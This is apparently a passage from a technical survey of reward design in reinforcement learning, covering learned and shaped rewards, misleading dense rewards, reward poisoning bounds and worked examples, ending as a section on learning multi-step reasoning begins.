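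When a learner has limited abilities, the best reward to train on can differ from the true one. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed this view in 2009 under the name "optimal rewards", and Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed it for limited learners in 2010. With unlimited experience and computing power, no reward could beat the original, because training on it would already give the optimal policy. On the lock with n = 100, random play with the sparse reward has about one chance in 10,000 of success, so the dense reward greatly helps a learner that explores randomly. A systematic learner succeeds with either reward. The best reward therefore depends on the learner and on n as well as on the task.

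Brute-force search requires training a learner on every candidate reward. To avoid this, some researchers replace the outer score with a quantity that is easier to compute, and others calculate how a small change in the reward would change the trained policy.

### A linear program for rewards

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities and the target policy π⁺ that the agent should learn. They drew about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, and only 5,000 made the target policy optimal. How often Q-learning preferred the target action during its first 10,000 steps varied widely across these 5,000 rewards.

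They looked for properties that predict this speed and chose two, the action gap and the subjective discount. The subjective discount is how low the discount factor can go before the target policy stops being optimal. The learner still trains with the task's own discount, so the subjective discount describes how far ahead the learner must look under that reward. In the random sample, rewards with a low subjective discount usually led to faster learning.

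The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so a linear program can search for rewards with both properties. Let R(i) be the reward for states of type i, such as "goal" or "lava". Let D(s, i) be the expected discounted number of visits to states of type i when the agent starts in s and follows π⁺, and let D_a(s, i) be the same number when its first action is a. The program chooses the rewards R(i) and a number δ to

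$$\text{maximize } \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \left[D(s,i)-D_a(s,i)\right]R(i)\ge\delta,\quad \sum_i \left[\tilde D(s,i)-\tilde D_a(s,i)\right]R(i)\ge\delta,\quad -1\le R(i)\le 1,$$

for every state s and every action a other than the target action. D̃ is D computed with a lower discount. The designer looks for the lowest such discount at which δ is still at least 0.01.

Murphy's column of five cells is small enough to solve by hand. Each of the three inner cells gives a reward of c, the bottom cell gives g, the top cell gives l, and the target policy always moves down. With γ = 0.9 and only the first set of constraints, the action gap is 0.9(1.9c + 0.81g − l) in the upper inner cell and 1.539(0.1g − c) in the middle one. The gap in the lower inner cell is always larger than in the middle one. The program's solution has g = 1, l = −1 and the value of c that makes the upper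 and middle gaps equal.

| Inner cells, bottom, top | Gap in the upper inner cell | Gap in the middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| −0.454, 1, −1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| −1, 1, −1 | −0.08 | 1.69 |

In the last row, the penalty per step is so large that an agent in the upper inner cell gets a higher return by ending the episode at the top.

On the lava grid, Q-learning preferred the target action in 88,364 of 100,000 steps with the program's reward, about 6% more than the 83,666 with the usual hand-written reward. The program could push the subjective discount to nearly zero, but learning was fastest at an intermediate value. Sowerby and colleagues suspect that this is the same regularizing effect that Jiang and colleagues found for a lower training discount.

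### What the action gap measures

Sowerby and colleagues trained Q-learning on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent can move left or right. The smallest action gap was 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step, and 0.0509 with both. The rewards with larger gaps led to faster learning.

The action gap may not be the cause of the faster learning. If a policy reaches the goal and its return with the goal reward is G, its return with the step penalty is (G − 1)/(1 − γ) = 20(G − 1). This is why the first two gaps differ by a factor of 20. But multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't affect learning for a table-based Q-learner whose estimates start at zero, since it multiplies all the estimates by 20 too. The difference in learning comes from subtracting 1, which makes the starting estimates optimistic, as in the analysis by Koenig and Simmons. With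 rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the action gap partly measures how much of the permitted range a reward uses.

In the chain experiments, the agent learned more slowly with a subgoal reward of −0.7 at every third state and −1 elsewhere than with no subgoal rewards. It learned faster when the linear program chose the subgoal rewards, which rise towards the goal. The program also produced a reward for every state with a subjective discount of only 0.21, but another equally dense reward, with an action gap close to zero, did much worse. Sowerby and colleagues conclude that designers should penalize steps, raise subgoal rewards as the goal gets closer, and use dense rewards only if they design them carefully. Their evidence comes almost entirely from Q-learning on two small tasks.

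### Informative rewards that people can read

A reward for every state is hard for a person to check. In the doctoral thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) looks for rewards that are both informative and easy to interpret. The thesis includes EXPRD, a method published in 2021, which treats a reward as explicable if it speeds up learning and is nonzero in only a few states.

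EXPRD measures informativeness by how soon the reward reveals a mistake. Let δ*(s, a) be the amount an action a loses in the original task compared with the best action in s. Let δ_h(s, a) be the amount it loses under the designed reward within the next h steps after it, if the agent otherwise acts optimally. In the version that Devidze used in the experiments, the informativeness of a reward is

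$$I(R) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a\text{ not optimal}}\max\left(0,\;\delta^*(s,a)-\delta_h(s,a)\right),$$

where h takes the values 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The highest possible score is zero, when every mistake shows its full cost at every horizon.

In the sparse lock with γ = 1, a wrong first choice reduces the return by 1, but the loss appears only at step 20, so four of the five horizons are too short to include it. Counting every position this way gives the scores below.

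| Reward | States with a nonzero reward | I(R) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | −47 |
| Sparse, plus 1 for the right choice at positions 5, 10 and 15 on the right path | 4 | −12 |
| Sparse, with V* as the potential | 20 | 0 |

Adding three states removes about three quarters of the shortfall. Devidze proves that using V* as the potential always reaches the maximum of zero, but this usually requires a nonzero reward in most states.

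EXPRD also requires every optimal policy under the new reward to be optimal under the original one. Unlike potential-based shaping, it lets the new reward rule out some of the original optimal policies, which gives the designer more freedom. Once the designer has fixed which states may have a reward, finding the most informative reward is a concave optimization problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. Choosing the states is harder, so EXPRD adds them one at a time, picking whichever raises the score most.

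For a version of the criterion that also penalizes large rewards, this greedy procedure achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^{−c} of the largest improvement possible with the same number of states, where c depends on the criterion's curvature and gradients. The guaranteed fraction is 63% for c = 1 and less than 10% for c = 0.1. The guarantee covers only improvement in the informativeness score, not how much faster an agent learns.

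Devidze tested this with Q-learning in a grid of 49 cells and four rooms, where the only original reward was at the goal. A hand-written reward of +1 for optimal actions and −1 for others in five important states led the agent to a suboptimal policy. EXPRD fixed this by designing different rewards for the same five states. When it chose the states itself, three were enough for similar performance. In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key on a line before going to the goal. Q-learning failed with the original reward but succeeded with EXPRD's reward, which included a large reward for picking up the key.

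### Rewards that follow the learner

EXPRD fixes the reward before training, but as the learner improves, it no longer needs guidance in states it has mastered. The 2024 paper in the thesis introduces EXPADARD, in which a teacher redesigns the reward during training based on the learner's current policy π.

The ideal score would be the learner's performance after its next update. Devidze works this out for a learner that makes one policy-gradient update and looks one step ahead, and arrives at a formula that doesn't require running the learner:

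$$I(R) = \sum_s w(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)^2\left[A(s,a)-\bar A(s)\right]\left[R(s,a)-\bar R(s)\right].$$

A(s, a) is how much better or worse it is to take action a in state s than to follow the teacher's policy, and Ā and R̄ are averages over the learner's choices. The weight w(s) is larger for states that both the teacher and the learner visit often. The score is high when actions with above-average A also have above-average reward.

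Suppose a state has two actions, the wrong one lowers the return by 1, and the teacher gives a reward of 1 for the right one. If the learner chooses correctly with probability p, the state adds 2p²(1 − p)²w to the score. This is 0.125w for p = 0.5 and 0.016w for p = 0.9, so the teacher gains little by rewarding what the learner already does. But it is only 0.0045w for p = 0.05, because a policy-gradient learner barely changes a choice that it almost always makes. The criterion therefore also gives little weight to states where the learner is almost always wrong, which are where the learner needs help most.

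In experiments on the four rooms and the key task, a policy-gradient learner converged faster with EXPADARD than with EXPRD's fixed reward. The advantage was larger for a group of learners with five different starting policies, most of which were prone to mistakes in certain states. Devidze notes that changing the reward during training could also make learning unstable.

### Differentiating through one update

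A learner can also adjust its own reward. In LIRPG, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Devidze describes, the learner trains on the original reward plus a learned reward with parameters φ. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner updates its policy parameters θ to θ′ = θ + αg, where α is the step size and g is the policy gradient for the combined reward.
2. It estimates ∇J(θ′), the gradient of the original objective at the new policy.
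3. By the chain rule, the effect of φ on performance is dJ/dφ = ∇J(θ′) · dθ′/dφ, and the learner moves φ in the direction that increases J.

The result of the last step is a hypergradient, the derivative of the outer score with respect to the reward's parameters.

The sparse lock shows how this can fail. Suppose φ contains an extra reward for the right choice at each position, and all of these rewards start at zero. If every choice has a probability of one half and α = 1, then dθ′/dφ is 0.25 for each position, but the gradient of the original objective is 2⁻²¹. Their product is about 0.0000001. The learner has to discover from the original reward which extra rewards would help, so it is stuck for the same reason as before. Devidze points out that such methods can't update their reward until they have received a nonzero original reward.

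The 2022 paper in the thesis therefore introduces EXPLORS, a method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states. The paper's main theorem concerns a chain with a goal n₁ steps to the right of the start and n₂ useless states to the left. The table shows the theorem's expected number of steps for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

| What the learner adds to the original reward | Steps to learn the optimal policy |
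|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus | 1,240 |
| Learned reward | at least 524,288 |
| Both | at most 62 |

The theorem uses a simplified learner and simplified versions of each method. Each move in this chain takes the agent one state left or right, so random moves would reach the goal after about 1,300 steps on average. The exponential learning time must therefore come from how the simplified learner behaves, not from the distance to the goal. The comparison still illustrates how the bonus helps the agent find the reward and the learned reward helps the agent exploit it.

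### Differentiating through a trained learner

One update is a short-sighted way to judge a reward, because a reward may pay off only after many updates. A designer could record all the updates and differentiate through them, but the memory needed grows with their number. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, avoid this with a method they call BARFI. (This is a different group from the one behind UCBVI-Shaped.)

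The designer supplies an auxiliary reward that may be good or bad. BARFI learns, for every state, how much weight to give it and the original reward, and what else to add. Its inner learner trains until its policy parameters stop changing at some value θ*. There, the learner's update Δ(θ*, φ) is zero. If φ changes slightly, θ* must change so that the update stays zero, which gives

$$\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}=-H^{-1}A, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\phi}=-\nabla J(\theta^*)\,H^{-1}A,$$

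with H = ∂Δ/∂θ and A = ∂Δ/∂φ. The formula depends only on the end point of training, so the designer doesn't need to record how the learner got there.

For example, suppose a learner makes a single choice and is right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). It receives a reward of φ when right and a penalty of 0.1θ² on its parameter, so its update is φp(1 − p) − 0.2θ. For φ = 1, training stops at θ* = 0.988, where p = 0.729. There A = 0.198 and H = −0.290, so dθ*/dφ is 0.68 and dp/dφ is 0.135. The formula therefore predicts that raising φ to 1.1 raises p by 0.0135. When the learner is retrained with φ = 1.1, p rises by 0.0128.

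H has one row and one column for each policy parameter. For a policy with a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at the usual precision. BARFI approximates the product with H⁻¹ by a series of products that are faster to compute and don't require storing H, so its memory use and computing time grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

The method assumes that the inner learner converges and that H has an inverse. If training stops early, the formula describes the converged learner rather than the current one. A deeper problem is that the end point of training doesn't show how quickly the learner reached it. A potential doesn't change which policies are optimal, so if the learner always ends at the same optimal policy, the hypergradient with respect to the potential is zero, however much training time the potential would save.

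Gupta and colleagues reintroduce a preference for fast learning by also learning the training discount and subtracting a multiple of it from the outer score. Among rewards that lead to equally good policies, BARFI then favours those that work with a low training discount, as Sowerby's program does with the subjective discount. The discount measures how far ahead the learner has to look, not how many episodes it needs.

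Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the auxiliary reward and with using it as a potential. The first two columns show Cart Pole scores, where the maximum is 500, and the last two show Mountain Car scores, where 1 is close to the best.

| Method | Cart Pole, helpful auxiliary reward | Cart Pole, misleading | Mountain Car, helpful | Mountain Car, partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
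| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple addition | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| As a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did well in all four cases, though slightly worse than simple addition when the auxiliary reward was good. The last row isn't a fair test of potential-based shaping, because most of these auxiliary rewards depend on the action, and Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state. The scores measure how good the policies became, so they show that BARFI is robust to bad auxiliary rewards more than that it learns from less experience.

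### When the best policy jumps

Calculating the hypergradient also requires the trained policy to change smoothly with the reward. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of x and a reward of 0.5. The optimal policy changes only when x passes 0.5, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) uses an inner problem that rewards the agent for choosing somewhat randomly. With a weight of 0.1 on this randomness, the agent chooses x with probability 0.5 when x = 0.5 and 0.73 when x = 0.6, so the designer can calculate a useful derivative.

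*From Data to Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of implicit derivative to learn rewards for maximum likelihood estimation, a method of fitting models to data. It assumes that the inner training reaches a local optimum, on the grounds that this is plausible for any modern optimizer. The assumption is harder to justify in reinforcement learning, where a learner that has found no reward also stops changing. Gradient steps on the reward can at best be expected to reach a point where the hypergradient is zero, and in the sparse lock it is almost zero from the start.

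Noise in the estimated gradients is another difficulty. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related two-level problem, in which an adversary picks the worst plausible reward for the learner. Many rewards differ only by a potential and so rank all policies the same way, and noise makes the adversary switch among them. Keeping one reward from each such group gave higher returns in fewer training steps on all their benchmarks. A designer who wants fast learning can't simplify the search this way, because a potential can change the speed of learning.

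### Does the search need the answer?

A common objection to this approach is that it is circular, because Sowerby's program and EXPRD both start from a policy that the learner is supposed to find. In the lock, a dense reward that marks the right choice at each position contains the code, so only someone who knows the code can write it.

One reply is that the learner may be unable to copy a known policy. Devidze's examples include people who learn from educational games or training simulators, where the teacher has the solution but the student still has to practise.

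The teacher can also work from a rough solution. For the key task, Devidze solved a simplified version with 40 states and used the resulting reward to train an agent on a finer version. For EXPADARD, Devidze proves that in a simplified setting, the learner converges to the policy that picks the action with the highest teacher advantage A(s, a) in each state. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to the number of actions. The learned policy can be near-optimal even if the teacher's own policy isn't.

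Methods such as LIRPG and EXPLORS need no teacher, but they have to learn the reward from the learner's own experience. That reward can reinforce a success the learner has already had or encourage it to visit new states, but it can't pick out the correct sequence of actions in a combination lock the learner has never opened.

A designer who instead tries out many rewards has to make up for the episodes used in the trials. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 episodes with the original reward and 100 with the best alternative, and the designer finds that alternative by testing 100 candidates for 1,000 episodes each. The search takes 100,000 episodes and saves 900 per learner, so it reduces the total only if at least 112 learners use the new reward. This assumes the later learners resemble the one in the trials, and in Devidze's experiments a fixed reward fell further behind an adaptive one when the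 learners started from different policies.

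## When informative rewards slow learning or trap it

A reward that usually leads towards the goal can also lead into a dead end. Even if the best policy stays the same, the learner may take longer to find it because it first has to correct the misleading guidance. Worse, the learner may settle on a policy that no small change improves.

Potential-based shaping should be able to slow learning but not trap it. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's score of the agent's progress as the potential, and prove that the optimal policies do not change however wrong the scores are. They conclude that a poor potential can only slow learning. They checked the result by computing the value of all four deterministic policies in a task with three states. The best policy stayed best under each of four potentials, including one with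 values 10 to 20 times the reward.

The check involves no learner, so it doesn't measure how much a bad potential slows learning. In at least one case the final state had a nonzero potential. This did no harm here, but it can change the best policy if the episode ends in that state, as in Grześ's example.

### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose an agent stands at the bottom of a corridor, and the goal is two cells to its right, behind a wall. The only route leads up five cells, across two and down five. The agent can move one step forward or back along this route, and a step back at the start leaves it where it is. The designer measures the distance to the goal in cells, ignoring the wall. This distance is 2 at the start, rises to 7 after the five steps up, and then falls to 0 at the goal.

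If the potential is the negative of the distance and γ = 1, each of the first five moves forward earns −1, so an ε-greedy learner that maximizes only the next reward prefers to step back. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it steps forward with probability 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an unshaped learner that chooses at random. Each step back moves the learner back only one cell. The random learner needs 30 steps on average to reach the top of the wall, and the shaped learner needs about 2.9 million if its preferences don't change.

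Learners that update their values do change their preferences. For example, a Q-learner might also receive −1 for every step and replace each old estimate with the new one. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it starts with an estimate of −2 at the bottom of the corridor, where the true value is −12. Each time it steps into the wall or goes back down, some estimate in the corridor falls. Once the estimates there are lower than those at the top, the learner leaves. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties by stepping back, it reaches the goal after 85 steps without random exploration, and by then its estimate for the bottom has fallen to −12.

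The same learner without the potential reaches the goal after 36 steps. The misleading potential more than doubles that time, but it doesn't trap the learner, because the step penalty keeps lowering the estimates of any place where the learner stays.

Experience doesn't help if the dead end is the best place under the new reward. Suppose the designer uses minus the distance as the per-step reward instead of as a potential. Staying at the bottom earns −2 per step forever, while going round earns between −3 and −7 at first and then less negative rewards until the episode ends.

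| Discount factor | Value of staying at the bottom | Value of going round the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −20 | −30 |
| 0.99 | −200 | −44 |

With γ = 0.9, more data only makes the learner more certain that it should stay. The goal reward would have to exceed about 32 to change this. With γ = 0.99, going around is better, so accurate value estimates lead the learner out.

### Deception in search

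Researchers who evolve programs instead of training them ran into the same difficulty. Their algorithms keep a population of candidates, score each with a fitness function and make changed copies of the best ones. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm doesn't reach the objective in a reasonable time because the fitness function leads it the wrong way. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer has to push both fingers further in, which seems like the wrong direction.

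A deceptive fitness function also removes the candidates that would have led to a solution. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the standard test, a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. If fitness depends on how close the robot gets to the goal, selection discards robots that leave a dead end, because they finish farther from the goal than robots that stay in it.

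Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. For a maze robot, the score could be how far its end point is from those of other robots. Novelty search took significantly fewer trials to find a robot that solved the maze than search by distance to the goal. In a second task, it produced two-legged walkers that travelled significantly further than those selected for walking.

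Novelty search works because many different programs behave in the same way, so the search runs out of simple behaviours and has to try more complex ones. The wall maze has only 13 places where the agent can end up, so a search for new end points soon finds the goal. In the lock where every partial code is its own state, there are about a million end points, all equally novel, so novelty gives no guidance. Lehman and Stanley say their method is no panacea.

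Jones and Forrest (1995) proposed measuring difficulty by how well fitness tracks the real distance to the goal. The wall maze shows why such an average can miss a trap. Over all 13 cells, the correlation between the distance that ignores the wall and the number of steps left is about 0.43, which suggests a moderately useful signal. But in the six cells from the bottom to the top of the wall, where the agent starts, the correlation is −1.

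### How slowly a policy gradient recovers

A policy-gradient learner can have much more trouble leaving a dead end than Q-learning does, because it learns about each action in proportion to how often it takes that action. Suppose an episode lasts five moves, and the learner gets a reward of 1 only if it moves forward every time. As in the lock, the policy has one parameter θ per cell and moves forward with probability p = 1/(1 + e^{−θ}). The derivative of the expected return with respect to each θ is p⁵(1 − p).

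With exact gradients and a step size of 1, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 needs about 50 updates to raise every p to 0.9. If a distance reward first lowers p to 0.05 in every cell and the designer then removes that reward, the derivative is about 50,000 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and the learner needs about 730,000 updates just to get back to 0.5.

Delays can also build up from one state to the next. If the right action in a state looks worse than the alternative for t updates, its probability falls to about 1/t. Once it looks better, the learner needs roughly another t updates to recover. If the right action in the next state starts to look better only after this recovery, and this repeats along the chain, the delay doubles with each state.

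Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that the worst case is far slower than this. They study the softmax policy gradient, which gives each action in each state its own parameter, as the example does in a simpler form. With step size η, the number of updates can be as large as

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{\Omega\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)}},$$

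where Ω means "at least proportional to". The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ). If the hidden constant were 0.1, a task with ten states and γ = 0.98 could take 10³² updates.

The learner in this result has exact gradients, a harmless initial policy and starting states that make exploration easy. Long plateaus can therefore have causes other than poor exploration, and more samples wouldn't shorten the plateaus in this result. The theorem describes the algorithm's worst case and doesn't compare dense with sparse rewards. Li and colleagues suggest changing the update rule or adding regularization, which could, for instance, stop probabilities from getting so close to zero.

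### Using a second attempt to find the trap

A designer who knew where the dead end was could add a reward for staying away from it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, let the learner find it instead. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal. The place where each episode ends becomes an "anti-goal" for the other. An episode that ends in state s gets a reward of 1 if s is close enough to the goal g, and otherwise

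$$r' = \min\left[0,\; -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar g)\right],$$

where d is the distance and ḡ is the anti-goal. The learner always trains on the episode that ended farther from the goal. It uses the closer one only if that episode reached the goal or if the two ended near each other, because training on the closer one would pull the policy further into the trap.

In the wall maze, suppose one episode ends at the bottom of the corridor and the other ends i cells higher. The second endpoint is 2 + i cells from the goal and i cells from the anti-goal, so its reward is −(2 + i) + i = −2, whatever i is, and the reward no longer favours the bottom over the rest of the corridor. If the second episode instead ends just past the top, its endpoint is 6 cells from both the goal and the anti-goal, so its reward is 0, which gives the learner a reason to get over the wall.

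The bonus also disappears when it is no longer needed. Once one of the two episodes ends at the goal, the two distances in the formula are equal for the other episode, which gets 0 if it fails and 1 if it succeeds, as with the original sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues ran each method five times. In a maze with continuous movement, PPO with the plain distance reward always went into a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it solved the maze in all five runs. Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats the place a failed episode reached as the goal, succeeded in one run. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, PPO with the distance reward also failed. Hindsight Experience Replay found the goal in three of five runs but never performed well, and a bonus for surprising states worked in two runs.

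A distance reward can also trap an agent by teaching it not to act. In another task, the agent had to copy a picture by switching pixels on a 13×13 grid, and its distance from the goal was the number of wrong pixels. The agent can solve this task without ever moving away from the goal. But if the picture has ten pixels on, a switch at a random position is right only about 6% of the time, so an untrained agent usually loses reward when it switches a pixel. PPO learned not to switch pixels and made no progress. In a similar building task in the game *Minecraft*, an agent trained on the plain distance reward learned within about 1,000 episodes never to place blocks. Sibling Rivalry solved both tasks, but Hindsight Experience Replay also solved the pixel task.

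Sibling Rivalry requires full episodes, control over the start and the goal, and a distance function. In the appendix, Trott and colleagues made a U-shaped maze longer, until nearly every point on the way out was farther from the goal than the dead end. The method still worked fairly well, but only with a carefully chosen threshold for when to train on the closer episode.

### How small a misleading reward can be

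In 2020, Zhang, Ma, Singla and Zhu studied reward poisoning, in which an attacker changes each reward by at most Δ to make a Q-learner adopt a policy the attacker chose. They derived one threshold for Δ below which no attack can succeed, and another above which an attack is possible.

If an attacker changes each reward by at most Δ, the value of any policy changes by at most Δ/(1 − γ), and the difference in value between two policies changes by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). So if the best policy is better than the attacker's by g, the attacker needs Δ to be at least g(1 − γ)/2 to make the two policies equal in value, and any smaller change is in the safe region.

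In the wall maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, going round the wall is worth 0.895 and staying at the bottom is worth 0. The formula gives a safe limit of about 0.0045 on the change to each step's reward. An attacker who adds Δ for each step at the bottom and subtracts Δ for each step on the way out makes staying the better choice once Δ exceeds 0.008. The limit falls as γ rises, because small rewards for staying add up over a longer horizon.

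So a reward change of less than 1% of the goal reward can reverse the best policy, while a potential 20 times as large as the reward can leave that policy unchanged. Because the size of an added reward is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, a designer should check whether the learner can keep collecting it.

Zhang, Ma, Singla and Zhu also compared attacks that depend only on the current transition with adaptive attacks that use the learner's current estimates. Under mild conditions, adaptive attacks need a number of steps polynomial in S, while non-adaptive ones need exponentially many. A badly designed fixed reward resembles a non-adaptive attack. A reward that adapts to the learner's progress, like Devidze's, could teach the wrong thing much faster if it is badly designed.

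### Negative results from 2026

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write shaping rewards for PPO agents. One recurring mistake was reward flooding, in which the agent collects so many small bonuses that it has little incentive to finish the task. The table shows the agents' success rates in three small grid worlds over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

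| Task | No shaping | First reward the model wrote | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal past lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Find a key and open a door, 5×5 grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| Same, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | (varied widely) | 97.6% |

For the revisions, the model was given the results of up to three short trial runs and warnings such as "high reward but few successes". In the lava task, even the revised reward was worse than none. If the reported spreads (about 24 and 19 points) are standard deviations, the 26-point drop for the first reward is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The drop in the smaller key task could be due to chance.

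The revised reward clearly beat no shaping only on the 8×8 grid. But much of the benefit of revision came from telling the model in advance which mistakes to avoid. When Wang and colleagues gave the same advice before the first attempt, none of the six comparisons between first attempts and revisions remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Potential-based shaping can also hurt learning. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy to earn reward and a backup policy that takes over when an action looks too risky. An automaton (a small state machine) tracks how close the agent is to breaking a safety rule. They used value iteration on the automaton to compute a potential, then added it to the backup policy's cost function so that moving closer to a violation was penalized more. In a 15×15 grid, this made learning slightly less stable and led to a suboptimal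 result. In a baseline that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, the same potential made the agent so cautious that it earned no reward.

A second potential, based on the number of steps back to the automaton's initial state, helped both methods. The size of the effects is unclear because Goodall and Belardinelli tested only one grid and show learning curves without final figures. They attribute the baseline's failure to the difficulty of balancing penalty and reward. Another possible cause, at least for the backup policy, is that its costs aren't discounted until a violation, while the shaping formula discounts the next potential. If so, the potentials don't cancel, and the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

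Making a reward easier to earn can also leave performance unchanged. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs for competitions. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test whose input was shorter than a set limit, and 0 otherwise. They trained separate models with limits from 100 to 1,000,000 characters, and one with no limit. A lower limit lets slow but correct programs earn the reward more often.

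On hard problems, all the models ended up on roughly the same trade-off curve. A higher limit led to fewer programs running out of time or memory but more giving wrong answers. The share of problems solved, measured on all tests, hardly changed. To check whether the slow programs contained hidden mistakes, Zheng and colleagues gave them 100 times as much time, and between 16% and 40% then passed. The trade-off remained after they relabelled the ones with mistakes. Each of these rewards is all-or-nothing, so the experiment shows the effect of a looser standard for success, not of feedback on intermediate steps.

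### Remedies from inside the trap

Most remedies are designed to keep the early benefit of a dense reward without its long-term harm, but only some help a learner that is already trapped.

| Remedy | How the reward changes | What a trapped learner needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Annealing | The weight of the dense reward falls on a fixed schedule | Enough random exploration to find the goal by itself |
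| Adaptive weighting | The learner adjusts the weight by its effect on the original return | Some variation in the original return |
| Self-balancing reward | The place where another attempt ended becomes a place to avoid | A distance function and attempts that end in different places |
| Switching to the sparse reward | The dense reward disappears at once | Enough random exploration to find the goal by itself |

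Annealing and switching restore the original objective, so the final policy can be optimal, but neither restores the amount of exploration the learner did early in training. In the policy-gradient example, the learner still needed 730,000 updates after the distance reward was removed. The designer has to remove the dense reward after it has helped but before the policy becomes too deterministic, and a fixed schedule can't ensure this for a new task. Designers face a similar choice with HuRL, which raises the training discount to phase out its guess of the values.

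Adaptive weighting avoids the schedule. BARFI used it to overcome a misleading extra reward in Cart Pole, where the original reward arrives at every step, so the learner could soon measure the harm. In the wall maze with the original reward only at the goal, the learner can't measure the harm until it first reaches the goal. LIRPG has the same problem in the sparse lock.

Sibling Rivalry can take effect before the first success because it needs only the distance between end points. But if both attempts keep ending at the bottom of the corridor, each gets a reward of −2, and the learner can't tell which was better. The method therefore still depends on some randomness in the policy, which may be why a longer U-shaped maze left so little room for error in the choice of threshold.

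## Learning multi-step reasoning from worked steps or from answers alone

The learners so far had to find rewards by acting. In supervised learning, the learner is given questions with their correct answers, so it has nothing to explore. Its feedback can still be sparse, with only the final answer to each question (outcome supervision), or dense, with the intermediate steps as well (process supervision). Researchers call the steps a language model writes before answering a chain of thought, and much of the theory is about why these steps help.

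Worked steps can reduce both the number of examples a learner needs to identify the right rule and the computation it needs to find that rule. One saving can be far larger than the other, as in the parity problem.

### Parity with four bits

A question is a string of n bits. The answer is 1 if the bits at certain hidden positions add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. The hidden positions are the same for every question, and the learner has to find them.

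Suppose n = 4 and the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i is one of them and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives an equation in v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, with 1 + 1 = 0 because we only care whether a sum is odd or even.

| Question | Answer | Equation | Running parity after each bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | v₁ + v₂ = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | v₂ + v₃ = 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
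| 0011 | 0 | v₃ + v₄ = 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | v₁ + v₃ + v₄ = 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

Adding the last two equations gives v₁ = 1, because v₃ and v₄ each appear twice and cancel. The first equation then gives v₂ = 0, the second v₃ = 1 and the third v₄ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs about n + 1.6 random examples on average, and its computing time grows only as n³. The answers alone therefore contain enough information to find the positions. No method can reliably do so with fewer than n examples, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets of positions and each answer is a single bit.

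### Why gradient descent gets stuck

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error. In parity, the average error gives almost no hint about which positions matter. A learner that guesses positions 1 and 3 misses only position 4, but it answers correctly only when the fourth bit is 0, which happens on 8 of the 16 possible questions. Every other wrong guess also gets exactly 8 right, so, as in the sparse lock, the score doesn't show which guesses are close.

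Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how weak the signal is. Let h be the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, and let p be the network's output. The gradient of the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[p\,\nabla p]-\mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla p].$$

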